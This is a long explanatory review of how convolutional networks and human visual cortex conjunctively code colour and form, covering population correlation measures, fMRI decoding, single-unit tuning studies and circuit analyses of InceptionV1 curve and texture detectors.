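A network can develop strong interactions between colour and form even when colour doesn't indicate what the object is. Taylor and Xu examined a ResNet-50 trained on "stylised" photographs, in which the colours and textures of a randomly chosen painting had replaced the originals. This network had no consistent pairings of colour and object to learn, such as that bananas are yellow, but its correlations fell just as steeply for silhouettes, and slightly more steeply for textured objects. The slight difference for textured objects deserves little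 weight because the statistical test treated the 1,225 pairs as independent although they came from only 50 objects, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

The choice of objects could also have exaggerated the late differences in AlexNet, because Taylor and Xu picked the 50 from a set of 540 for producing dissimilar responses in that network's penultimate layer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in their pilot study, *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), they presented AlexNet with all 540 objects in 36 colours each and found the same decline.

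In the pilot, pairs of objects with similar colour arrangements in the first layer did not reliably have similar ones near the end, with a correlation of only 0.17 between the two layers. Pairs with similar forms tended to have similar colour arrangements, but the correlations were modest, at 0.1 to 0.3 across layers. The larger study likewise found no consistent trend in this relation. Similarity of form is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will code the colours of two objects similarly.

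Training on the same task seems to push rather different architectures towards similar ways of combining colour with form. In the 2021 study, the colour arrangements in different networks' penultimate layers were more like each other than like those in the same networks' first layers, although GoogLeNet diverged from the rest. In untrained networks, the arrangements changed in other ways across layers or hardly changed at all.

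### Why a multiplying layer can look independent

Taylor and Xu describe the early layers as coding colour and form almost independently, and they equate additive tuning in neurons with independence on their measure. If units add colour and form, the average correlation should be high. But a high correlation does not show that units add the two features, because units that multiply them can also produce a correlation of 1. This follows from the definition of distance, and the algebra is simplest for Euclidean distance, which they used in their control analysis.

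If every unit is additive, the difference between a unit's responses to two colours of the same object does not depend on the object's form, because the baseline and the form's contribution cancel. The distances between colours are therefore the same for every object, and the correlation is 1. A correlation below 1 shows that some units are not additive.

Now suppose that form b multiplies every unit's response to colour a by the same factor, or gain. The response of unit i is then

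r_i(a, b) = g(b) f_i(a).

A form with a gain of 2 doubles every distance between colours, but the correlation is still 1 because this rescaling does not affect it. The invented distances below compare three ways a layer might respond to a circle, given its responses to a square.

| Colours | Square | Circle, additive | Circle, shared gain of 2 | Circle, new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
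| Red and blue | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Correlation with square | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The main analysis, which also correlated responses in the first step, is even less sensitive to a shared gain. Multiplying two lists of responses by the same positive number does not change their correlation, so all 66 values stay the same.

The input image is an example of a shared gain. Suppose a silhouette of a hat covers 40,000 pixels and a silhouette of a necklace covers 10,000. Changing the object from red to green alters each covered pixel by the same amount, so the distance between the red and green images is proportional to the square root of the covered area. Every distance between colours is therefore twice as large for the hat, and the colour distances for the two objects have a correlation of 1. Taylor and Xu call the coding of colour and form in the pixels independent,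 which is correct by their measure, but the individual pixels multiply colour by shape, as in the filter derivation, rather than adding them.

A shared gain might seem a special case, since it makes all the units respond to form in the same way. A population with varied preferences can have the same property. Let each unit multiply one of several colour factors, f_j, by one of several form factors, g_k, and let there be a unit for every pairing of the two. The squared distance between two colours, a and a′, of an object with form b is

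Σ_j Σ_k [f_j(a) g_k(b) − f_j(a′) g_k(b)]² = (Σ_k g_k(b)²) × (Σ_j [f_j(a) − f_j(a′)]²).

The first bracket depends only on the form, and the second only on the two colours. Changing the form again scales all the distances by the same factor, so the correlation is 1, even though every unit in this population multiplies rather than adds.

Taylor and Xu do not name gain, but they note the general possibility that single units could combine colour and form while the arrangement of colours stays stable, provided the combinations are balanced. Their example is a network in which every unit selective for vertical red-green edges has a counterpart selective for vertical blue-yellow edges. The population with every pairing is a complete version of such a balanced network.

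There is another reason to be cautious about the high values at the start. In at least four of the five networks, the first sampled layer was a plain convolution without a ReLU, so its outputs were weighted sums of pixels. In the control analysis, which matched colours by their red, green and blue (RGB) values, the 12 colours lie on a circle in RGB space. For a silhouette, a weighted sum can only stretch or squash that circle into an ellipse. The 66 pairwise distances then depend on only three numbers, the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the direction of the stretch, so the arrangement can vary little between objects, whatever the filters have learned. The colours in the main analysis do not form an exact circle in RGB space, but Taylor and Xu's plots of two objects in AlexNet's first layer show roughly elliptical arrangements.

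The late decline is much stronger evidence than the early correlation, because additive units cannot produce it when the measure is Euclidean distance. Uneven pairing of colour and form lowers the correlation. For example, if units that respond to hats mostly distinguish red from green, while units that respond to chairs mostly distinguish blue from yellow, then red and green are far apart for hats and close together for chairs. These units could be graded multipliers, AND-like units or something else. Taylor and Xu caution that their result does not imply units tuned to one exact conjunction, and suggest nonlinear mixed selectivity as a plausible alternative.

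The measure therefore shows that colour and form become more unevenly paired with depth, but not that units add the two in early layers and multiply them in later ones. A first-layer filter can already multiply colour by shape before its ReLU, and a layer of such filters may still score close to 1.

### Colour and form in human visual cortex

In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory, which holds that the brain first codes features such as colour and orientation separately, then uses attention to combine those that share a location. Networks without attention can evidently learn to code such combinations in a single forward pass. This does not establish whether the human visual system also combines colour and form mainly at late stages.

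In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* (2022), Taylor and Xu used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They recorded from visual areas V1 (the first cortical stage of vision) to V4, and from higher areas that respond strongly to colour or to shape. In one experiment, they tested orientation, a simple form feature, by showing 12 people red or green spirals that turned clockwise or counterclockwise. In the other, they tested curvature, a more complex feature, by showing 13 people red or green patterns made of spiky or curvy shapes.

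Both colour and form were decodable in every area they tested except one colour-selective area, which carried no detectable information about form. Decoding here means training a linear classifier to identify the stimulus from the pattern of responses across voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures. Three further tests looked for interactions:

- **Transfer between colours.** A classifier learned to distinguish the two spiral directions in red and then had to distinguish them in green. A loss of accuracy compared with testing in the original colour suggests that the coding of orientation depends on colour. Taylor and Xu ran the same test with the roles of colour and form exchanged.
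- **Differences between patterns.** They subtracted the response to the red counterclockwise spiral from the response to the red clockwise one, and did the same for green. If a region only adds the features, the two differences are equal apart from noise. A classifier that can tell them apart has found an interaction.
- **Alternating pairs.** Some blocks alternated a red clockwise spiral with a green counterclockwise one, and others used the opposite pairing. Blood oxygen changes too slowly to follow stimuli that alternate every second, so the measured pattern approximates the sum of the two responses. An additive region gives the same sum for both pairings.

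The third test is the binding problem from the toy example of red squares and green circles, but with the two objects shown one after the other instead of side by side.

For colour and orientation, all three tests gave evidence of interaction in V1, V2 and a combined region covering V1 to V4, though some individual results only approached statistical significance. The alternating pairs also gave evidence of interaction in V3. Seymour and colleagues, using the same spirals in 2010, had reported such coding in V4 as well, but Taylor and Xu could not reproduce that result even when they normalised the data in the same way. For colour and curvature, they found only scattered effects that were not consistent across tests. Single features were much easier to decode than conjunctions in every region, and Taylor and Xu concluded that the coding was overwhelmingly additive, with a small interactive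 component in early visual cortex.

Coding that appears additive here may also include interactions that the analysis missed. Before training the classifiers, Taylor and Xu gave every response pattern the same mean and spread across voxels. This step would remove any interaction that made a whole region respond more strongly or weakly to a particular conjunction. Each voxel also pools the activity of many neurons. If neurons with different conjunctive preferences are evenly mixed within each voxel, their preferences average out, and fMRI cannot detect them. The absence of an interaction in higher areas is therefore weaker evidence than its presence in lower ones.

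*Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects* (Xu, Swinchoski and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of real objects. Twelve people remembered red or green bicycles and couches for about 11 seconds. While they viewed the images, a classifier trained to distinguish the objects in one colour did equally well in the other. During the delay, when the screen was blank, its accuracy on the other colour dropped in the shape-selective and colour-selective areas. Xu and colleagues suggest that feedback from other brain areas partly merges the two features in memory. The interaction was small, and colour was hard to decode from these objects. During viewing, colour was decodable only in the shape-selective and colour-selective areas, so the lack of a drop elsewhere is weak evidence of how other regions combine the features.

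Xu and colleagues contrast the independent coding of colour and form they found in the brain during viewing with the interactive coding in the higher layers of networks. The difference may be real, but the two results come from different measures. For networks, Taylor and Xu correlated the pattern of distances between colours across objects. The brain study used only two colours, which gives each object a single distance and leaves no pattern to correlate. A classifier can also transfer perfectly when the responses have changed, as long as they stay on the correct side of its boundary. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the differences between patterns, and again found no significant interaction during viewing. A fairer comparison would apply the same tests to networks and brains with the same images.

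Recordings from single neurons avoid the averaging within voxels. The conference abstract *Joint representation of color and orientation in human V1* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 600 neurons, about 20 per cent of which were tuned to both colour and orientation. That figure alone is compatible with adding, but Gong and colleagues also found significant nonlinear interactions, with orientation tuning that changed with the colour of the stimulus. They describe the interaction as accounting for a substantial fraction of the signal variance across the population. This sounds like more than the small component in the fMRI data, as expected if voxels average out much of the interaction. The comparison is loose because the abstract does not give the size of that fraction or the share of neurons with a nonlinear interaction.

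Both methods detect conjunctions of colour and orientation in V1, which counts against the view that conjunctions appear only at late stages of human vision. These findings don't establish that conjunctions of colour with complex forms appear equally early, since V1 neurons respond to small parts of the image and the fMRI tests with curvature found little evidence of colour-curvature conjunctions. In the networks, however, the interaction grew with depth even for simple oriented bars, so the emergence of complex forms doesn't fully explain the late rise.

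Early units in networks may still be tuned to combinations of colour and form, even though joint coding increases in later layers. Taylor and Xu discuss an earlier study that found units sensitive to both colour and orientation in a network's first convolutional layer as well as its last. They suggest that the tuning of those units could balance out across the population, which would leave the arrangement of colours the same for every object.

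## What does the tuning of single units show?

Taylor and Xu's measure compares whole populations of units, and a population can keep the same arrangement of colours for every object whether its units combine colour and form by adding or by multiplying. Experimenters can distinguish these cases in single units by varying two features, recording a unit's response to every combination, and comparing how well an additive and a multiplicative model predict the responses. Several groups have measured tuning in convolutional networks, but the studies that fitted both models seem to come from a single laboratory, and they did not vary colour.

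### How a tuning experiment on a network works

Stimuli can reveal an interaction between two features only if they pair every value of one with every value of the other. Tuning curves for one feature at a time can't show an interaction, but they can show other properties of a unit. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) used spatial and colour tuning curves to identify opponent units in convolutional layers, which are excited by one colour or pattern and suppressed by its opposite. Shallower networks learned a complex, nonlinear colour code, while deeper networks with a tight bottleneck (a layer with few channels) learned a simple opponent code in that layer.

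AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but most of them are copies of one another at different positions. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair therefore recorded only the central unit of each convolutional channel and every unit in the fully connected layers, 22,096 in total, for their 2018 paper *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. This total counts a channel again after each processing step, such as the ReLU or pooling, so the units share only 10,568 distinct sets of weights.

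Many units barely respond to simple stimuli. In AlexNet, 13 per cent of units gave no response to any of the shapes Pospisil and colleagues presented, and another 7 per cent responded to only one. They excluded units whose responses were much sparser or less sparse than those of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. Other researchers keep only the units with the strongest responses. With either rule, the results describe only the responsive units, not the whole layer.

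A network gives the same response every time it receives the same image. Even an interaction of 0.01 in a unit's responses is therefore real, whereas a small interaction measured in a neuron may be only noise. For network units, it is more useful to ask how much of the response the interaction accounts for. Because repeated trials are identical, researchers can't guard against overfitting by fitting a model to some trials and testing it on others, so they leave out some images and predict the responses to those.

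### The closest thing to a direct test

Ratan Murty and Arun first compared the additive and multiplicative models in monkeys. In their main experiment, they showed ten objects, each in nine versions that differed in size, position, rotation or viewpoint.

The two models' predictions are hard to tell apart, because a sum and a product of positive numbers rise and fall together. For random numbers averaging 10, Ratan Murty and Arun found a correlation of 0.98 between the sum and the product. Across four experiments on 307 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, one model fit clearly better than the other for only 46, and for 38 of those it was the multiplicative model. But when Ratan Murty and Arun simulated noisy neurons from each model's predictions, a linear classifier identified the object 96 per cent of the time from the multiplicative population and 87 per cent from the additive one.

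They then fitted the same models to a VGG network trained to classify objects, where the additive model did better. It also did better for a simple model of V1. Within the network, both models improved from layer to layer.

The network's units could have had interactions even though the additive model succeeded. Suppose a unit responds to a small cup with 1, a large cup with 3, a small shoe with 4 and a large shoe with 5. Its interaction term is 1 − 3 − 4 + 5 = −1. Fitted to all four responses, the additive model misses each by 0.25. For the network units, Ratan Murty and Arun computed the multiplicative prediction by multiplying the average response to each object by the average response to each version. In this example, that prediction, suitably scaled, misses each response by 0.54. It does worse because its interaction is positive and the unit's is negative.

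A baseline can also hide multiplication. Adding 10 to every response of the multiplicative unit in the first section's table gives 11, 13, 14 and 22. The interaction is still 6, but the product of averages now predicts only 2. Network units may have such baselines, so the comparison could underestimate how many of them multiply.

Ratan Murty and Arun also calculated an index of multiplicative separability. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of responses as a sum of products, and the index measures the share of the largest product. It was highest in the monkeys' neurons, lower in the network and lowest in the V1 model. A purely multiplicative unit scores 1, but the additive unit from the first section, with responses 1, 3, 4 and 6, still scores 0.91. A rising index is therefore poor evidence of multiplication.

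The trend across layers is more informative. If both models fit better in later layers, the responses that neither can describe, such as a preference for small cups but large shoes, must be shrinking. Later units seem to keep their preferences among objects more consistently as size, position and view change, whatever rule they use to combine these features.

The rule may depend on what a network has learned to do. Katti and Arun (2022), in *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding*, studied distorted text of the kind websites use to block automated programs. They showed monkeys eight characters at six positions, each undistorted or with one of three distortions. A product of character, position and distortion described the responses of inferior temporal neurons slightly better than a sum. For strings of two to six characters, a weighted sum of the responses to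 single characters was better than a product. Katti and Arun report that both rules also emerged in the later layers of networks trained to recognise letters and words. In VGG, by contrast, the sum was better for objects and their versions. The networks, images and attributes also differed between the two studies, so training for reading is only one possible reason for the different results.

Neither study settles how units combine colour with shape. Ratan Murty and Arun propose that the brain multiplies signals it needs to read out separately, such as an object's identity and its size, and adds signals it needs to integrate, such as the parts of an object. To support the claim about addition, they report that neurons added the responses to two parts on either end of a stem, and they cite McMahon and Olson's 2009 finding that shape and colour signals add linearly in the same brain region.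 They did not vary colour themselves, and they did not test the network on the two-part objects.

In a 2022–2023 project, Taylor planned something closer to the missing test: "synthetic neurophysiology" on feedforward networks, starting with units that preliminary analyses had identified as tuned to conjunctions. No single-unit results from the project appear to have been published. In 2026, Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, in *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, announced a talk by Taylor and Xu on colour and form, but its abstract describes only population results. One is that both the brain's object pathway and networks increasingly emphasise colour relative to orientation, while they de-emphasise it relative to curvature. It seems that no one has yet done the direct test, which would fit an additive and a multiplicative model of colour and shape to units layer by layer.

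### Curvature and position in AlexNet

Other tuning studies provide less direct evidence. Many neurons in V4 respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the same tuning in AlexNet, a 2012 network trained only on photographs. They used 51 simple shapes that other researchers had designed for V4 neurons, and showed each in white on black at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images.

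Their model gives each point j on the outline a curvature c_j, from −1 for a sharp hollow to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position a_j around the shape's centre. The predicted response is

R = k × max_j [exp(−(c_j − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a_j − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)].

The first factor is a bell-shaped tuning curve for curvature, with centre μ_c and width σ_c. The second is a similar curve for position, with centre μ_a and width σ_a, and k sets the scale. Taking the maximum means that only the best-matching point on the outline counts. For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

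Unit 113 in the second layer had a correlation of 0.78 with its best model. That model responds most strongly to sharp points at 135 degrees, the upper left, and its tuning widths are 23 degrees for position and 0.39 for curvature. A sharp point 46 degrees away from that position would contribute only 14 per cent of the maximum, and a straight piece of outline at that position only 4 per cent, so the model is close to an AND of position and curvature.

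The fits got modestly better with depth, and the best units were fit nearly as well as the best V4 neurons. Two controls show that the fits reflect learned tuning. After Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of units had correlations below 0.07, whereas 99 per cent had been above 0.07 before. In a network with random weights, only 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the highest correlations in the trained network.

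Pospisil and colleagues did not fit an additive model for comparison, so a good correlation with their model does not establish an interaction. The rotated shapes provide better evidence. Rotating a shape moves its points and hollows but does not change how curved they are, and the outline still surrounds the centre on every side. A unit that summed one contribution for each curvature and one for each position would therefore respond equally to every rotation. Units that fit the model well and have narrow position tuning must respond differently to different rotations, so they have an interaction between curvature and position. Other units responded to whole circles and had position tuning as broad as the fitting procedure allowed. The shapes give little evidence of this interaction in those units.

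A filter that sums pixels can have this kind of interaction without a ReLU, just as it can multiply colour by shape. For example, it can respond more strongly to a triangle pointing up than to the same triangle pointing down.

Unit 113 shows how the choice of features can mislead. Pospisil and colleagues ran 50,000 photographs through the network and traced the strongest responses back through the connections that contributed most. The unit responded to lines of one orientation and was suppressed by texture running roughly across them. Some of the test shapes have a point at the upper left formed by long lines of that orientation, which is enough to explain the unit's apparent preference for the combination. When they moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87 per cent of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes barely correlated with its preferences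 at the centre.

In the third to fifth layers, the photographs agreed better with the model. For example, one unit in the third layer responded to the lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and one in the fifth responded to upward-facing points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the fully connected layers, simple shapes no longer drove the units strongly. Among the ten best-fitting units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers two to four. The ratio rose to between four and five in layers six and seven, and to more than eight in the last layer.

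Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the late units are jointly tuned to many properties, including texture and colour. They leave open whether curvature tuning is independent of these properties, which cannot be tested with white shapes on black. The difference in response between photographs and shapes is compatible with adding, since an additive unit also responds more when more of its preferred features are present. Finding an interaction would require coloured and textured versions of the same shapes.

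Pospisil and colleagues also tested how shape combines with position in the image. They moved the shapes across each unit's receptive field and measured how well the unit's preferences among shapes at one place matched those at another. Their score is 1 if position only scales the responses to all the shapes. It is also 1 if position only adds a constant, because the calculation first subtracts the average response at each place. Like the trend in VGG, a high score therefore rules out irregular interactions but does not show whether the features combine by adding or multiplying.

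The score rose steeply with depth, and in the last four layers its median was about as high as in V4 or higher. Few units in the late layers of the untrained network reached the typical score of the trained ones, so convolution and pooling alone did not produce this rise. Training thus makes shape tuning more independent of position with depth, while Taylor and Xu found that it makes colour coding more dependent on form. The two results are compatible, because the network's task rewards responses that don't depend on where an object is, and pairs of features need not all change in the same way.

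### Pairs of objects, sizes and letters

The binding example in the first section assumed that a unit's response to two objects is the sum of its responses to each. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested this assumption in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. He placed one of four images above the centre and one of four others below it, and compared the responses to all 16 pairs with the responses to the images alone. In monkeys, the response to a pair is usually close to the average of the two single responses. In every network layer he tested, the typical response was between the average and the sum, though responses varied widely.

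Whether this is an interaction depends on which features we consider. Suppose a unit's response is 4 to a cup above the centre, 2 to a shoe below it, and 4.5 to both. If the features are the presence of each object and the response to the blank background is 0, the interaction term is 4.5 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −1.5, so the response is less than additive. But if the unit's response to a pair is always three quarters of the sum of its responses to the two objects alone, it is additive in their identities, because replacing the shoe with a hat changes the response by the same amount whatever object is above it. Tripp could have used his 16 pairs to test for an interaction between identities, but he only compared responses to pairs with responses to single images.

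A unit may also respond to the blank background, which is counted twice when the responses to the two objects are added. If the background alone gives a response of 1, an additive unit should respond to the cup and shoe together with 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. This is between the average of 3 and the sum of 6, like the responses Tripp found. He does not mention subtracting a background response in this experiment, so some of the units that fell short of the sum may have been additive.

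Scaling down the responses to all pairs by the same factor would not solve the binding problem, because an additive unit would still respond equally to both arrangements of the colours and shapes.

Tripp's experiment on size gives clearer evidence of an interaction. He presented several simple shapes at three sizes. If a unit added the effects of shape and size, or multiplied them as positive factors, its tuning curves for the three sizes would never cross. Many units had similar shape preferences at different sizes, with correlations above 0.75 between the curves. But few preferred the same size for every shape, so the curves did cross for most units. Shape and size must therefore have interacted in these units in a way that neither model describes, although the high correlations suggest that departures from the models were often modest. A larger share of units preferred the same position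 for nearly all shapes.

His orientation experiments, by contrast, show tuning but provide no evidence about conjunctions. Most neurons in the inferior temporal cortex have one preferred view of an object, but many network units responded to several separate orientations. Several peaks along a single feature are not an interaction between features, because a unit could respond to a car at 30 and 150 degrees and still add its orientation tuning to its tuning for colour.

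A more revealing test simplifies an image until the response falls. Keiji Tanaka and colleagues had used it on monkeys, and found that a neuron that responded best to a sketch of a striped cat responded as well to one striped ball on top of another. Tripp showed AlexNet 12 of their complex images and the simplified versions. Often, a substantial fraction of the units that preferred the complex image responded at least as strongly to the simplified one, so those units did not need the details that Tanaka's group had removed. The main exception was a person in a lab coat, simplified to a black circle above a white one. Very few units responded at least as strongly to the circles as to the person. A unit that computed an AND over the missing details would respond less strongly to the circles, but so would an additive unit.

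The interaction is easier to infer in networks trained to read. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, retrained image-recognition networks to recognise written words and found units that respond to a particular letter at a particular place counted from the left or right edge of the word. An additive unit would gain the same amount from its preferred letter in every place, so selectivity for a letter in one place requires an interaction between identity and position. Recognising words requires this conjunction, since "form" and "from" contain the same letters in a different order.

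### Are single units the right thing to measure?

Researchers often name a unit based on the few images that activate it most, but those images can make the unit look more selective than it is. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*, Gale and colleagues (2020) found high false-alarm rates in units that others had described as object detectors.

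False alarms matter because any one kind of object is rare. Suppose a unit exceeds a threshold for 40 of the 50 test images of one dog breed and for 2 per cent of the 49,950 images of other things. It has 999 false alarms, so 96 per cent of the images that activate it do not show the breed. Its ten strongest responses could still all be to images of that breed. The unit that responds to wolves' ears and steeples is a milder example, since anyone who saw only the wolves would have called it an ear detector.

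Klindt and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, questioned whether single units are the right object of study. They looked for directions, which are weighted sums of many units' responses, and found some that were easier to interpret than single units. If the network represents a feature by a direction that no single unit matches, the units' tuning curves will reflect mixtures of features and make the layer look less organised than it is.

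Switching from units to directions can also create or remove an apparent conjunction. For example, a network might have four AND-like units, one for each combination of two colours and two shapes. Their responses and some weighted sums of them are as follows.

| Unit or direction | Green square | Red square | Green circle | Red circle | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
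| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A + B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A + C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A − B − C + D | 6 | −6 | −6 | 6 | 24 |

Every unit is a perfect conjunction, yet A + B responds only to red and A + C only to circles. This is possible because a weighted sum of units has an interaction term equal to the same weighted sum of their interaction terms, so positive and negative terms can cancel. If every unit is additive, these terms are all zero, and any weighted sum of the units is additive too. A change of basis, which replaces the units with a new set of directions, can therefore spread an interaction over more directions or gather it into fewer, but it can't create one in a layer that has none.

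With two colours and two shapes, the whole interaction of a layer lies along a single direction, which for these four units is A − B − C + D. We can choose four perpendicular directions so that only this one shows an interaction, or so that all four do, as with the units themselves. The proportion of "conjunctive units" in the same layer is therefore 25 or 100 per cent depending on the choice, although the same information is available to the next layer. With more feature values, the interaction can occupy more directions, up to 11 × 49 = 539 for Taylor and Xu's 12 colours and 50 objects.

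Single units are worth studying because, in a standard network, the ReLU acts on each unit separately. This distinguishes units from other directions, although the next layer can use any weighted sum of the layer's outputs. If we replaced the units with a rotated set of directions before the ReLU, the network would compute something else. A threshold that turns a sum into an AND belongs to a particular unit, so an experimenter who wants to find where the interaction arises has to look at units, even if a direction describes the result more simply.

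Units can nevertheless acquire interactions that serve no purpose when a layer uses superposition, which means it represents more features than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly. Suppose two units represent the features red, circular and striped by directions 120 degrees apart, so that the first unit has weights of 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. Before the ReLU, this unit's response is 0 to neither red nor a circle, 1 to red alone, −0.5 to a circle alone and 0.5 to a red circle, so the interaction is zero. The ReLU changes the response to a circle alone to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the interaction −0.5. A tuning experiment would correctly show that the unit combines colour and shape nonlinearly. But the combination is a side effect of fitting three features into two units, and is not evidence that the network needs to detect red things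 that are not circles.

An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by measuring interactions for a whole layer as well as for each unit, for example by dividing the layer's total variance among colour, shape and their interaction. Rotating the axes does not change these shares. In the layer of four AND-like units, colour, shape and their interaction each account for a third of the variance, as they do in a single unit. The shares stay the same if we describe the layer by one conjunctive direction and three additive ones.

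## What do the weights show about how conjunctions are built?

Researchers have to read the weights to find which connections produce a unit's interaction, because tuning experiments can show only that the interaction exists. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI and its collaborators read the weights in parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It is one of the five architectures in which Taylor and Xu found that the coding of colour came to depend on form. The group's best explanations are of units that combine different aspects of form. A curve detector, for example, responds to a conjunction of orientations and positions, because an arc consists of short edges at particular angles in particular places.

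### Assembling a curve

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a family of curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The network builds them in stages:

1. The first layers contain units for edges and lines at particular orientations.
2. The third convolutional layer contains small curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.
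3. The next layer, mixed3a, contains better-formed curve detectors that still have this weak second response.
4. Mixed3b combines mainly the earlier curve and line detectors into ten curve detectors that lack it.

Each early curve detector connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the window. When the two units prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the shape of the curve. A piece of curve in that orientation therefore raises the sum if it lies where the whole arc would pass. This description is slightly simplified, because the network computes the connection in two steps with a ReLU between them, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together.

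Curves at the wrong angle inhibit unit 379, one of the ten detectors. Before the ReLU, straight lines mostly gave sums near zero, while the most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. The earlier units' outputs have passed through ReLUs and can't be negative, so an image can push the sum down only through negative weights.

Suppose a unit adds the outputs of four early detectors along an arc, each with a weight of 1, then subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. Each detector outputs 1 when its piece of the curve is present and 0 otherwise. The whole arc gives 4 − 2 = 2, and either half alone gives 2 − 2 = 0. The interaction between the two halves is 0 before the ReLU and 2 after it, so the ReLU makes the unit an AND of the halves.

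A busy texture with curves at every angle would also activate all four detectors, so the unit would again output 2 despite the threshold. Adding four detectors for the opposite orientation at the same places, with weights of −1, prevents this. The texture then activates all eight detectors, so the sum falls to −2 and the output is zero, while the clean arc still gives 2.

Unit 379 is less strict than the invented unit. When the researchers drew angles with two straight sides, the unit responded somewhat if only one side lay along its preferred curve, and most strongly if both did. It also responded weakly to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. It therefore combines its parts in a way that is somewhere between addition and a logical AND.

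The main test used artificial curves that varied in orientation and curvature. Each unit responded to curves near its preferred orientation, across a wide range of radii. The strongest responses were up to 24 standard deviations above the average response to photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, although the units responded more strongly when the two sides of a curve differed in colour. Units like these probably contribute little to the growing dependence of colour on form that Taylor and Xu measured. The tuning was less smooth than a simple account of the weights would suggest, since barely visible changes to a curve sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations.

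The results were less clear for photographs. One researcher sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing unit 379's responses. Clear and imperfect curves at the right orientation accounted for about 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The researchers attribute much of the rest to faint curves that the sorting missed. This seems plausible because tracing the responses back to the image often revealed such curves.

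To check their reading of InceptionV1's weights, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, rebuilt the curve circuit as a new five-layer network with hundreds of units, setting its weights by hand instead of copying them. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that combining aligned excitation, inhibition and thresholds is sufficient to detect curves. But the artificial detectors coped less well with varied colours and textures. The trained detectors also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain, and some of these may help them tolerate such variation.

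### Two textures side by side

A curve consists of similar parts, but some units in InceptionV1 need two different textures next to each other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen such units in mixed3a. Each responds when one side of its window contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other contains only gradual changes (low spatial frequency). They often respond to a sharply focused object against a blurred background, but also to the brushed metal of a music player beside its smooth screen.

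The strongest connections to these detectors come from two groups of units in the previous layer, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture. In a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, the fine-texture group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the coarse-texture group has the reverse. Detectors for other orientations use the same two groups with the pattern of weights rotated.

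The two patterns of weights are nearly mirror images, which suggests a simple model in which each half of the window is either fine or coarse and every weight is 1 or −1. The table shows the sum for a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, its output after the ReLU, and the total output of this detector and one with the opposite preference.

| Left half | Right half | Sum before ReLU | Output after ReLU | Total of two opposite detectors |
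|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Interaction term | | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Before the ReLU, the contributions of the two halves add together. The ReLU changes only the −2, to 0, which is enough to make the unit AND-like. Unlike the invented curve detector, this unit needs no subtracted constant, because the negative weights keep the sum at zero when only one half is correct.

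The last column is the exclusive-or from the first section, which is active whenever the two halves differ. The next layer seems to use the detectors in this way. For example, one mixed3b unit that responds to vertical boundaries has strong positive weights for both kinds of vertical high-low detectors. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest overall connections to the family, eight help detect boundaries, using edges and differences in colour as well as changes of texture.

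The real detectors are less symmetrical than this. For example, one of the units contributing to the fine-texture side itself detects texture contrast. But tests with artificial patterns support the account. When the researchers rotated images with fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full circle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, 29 to 33 per cent of the way through each network.

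### What the units leave out

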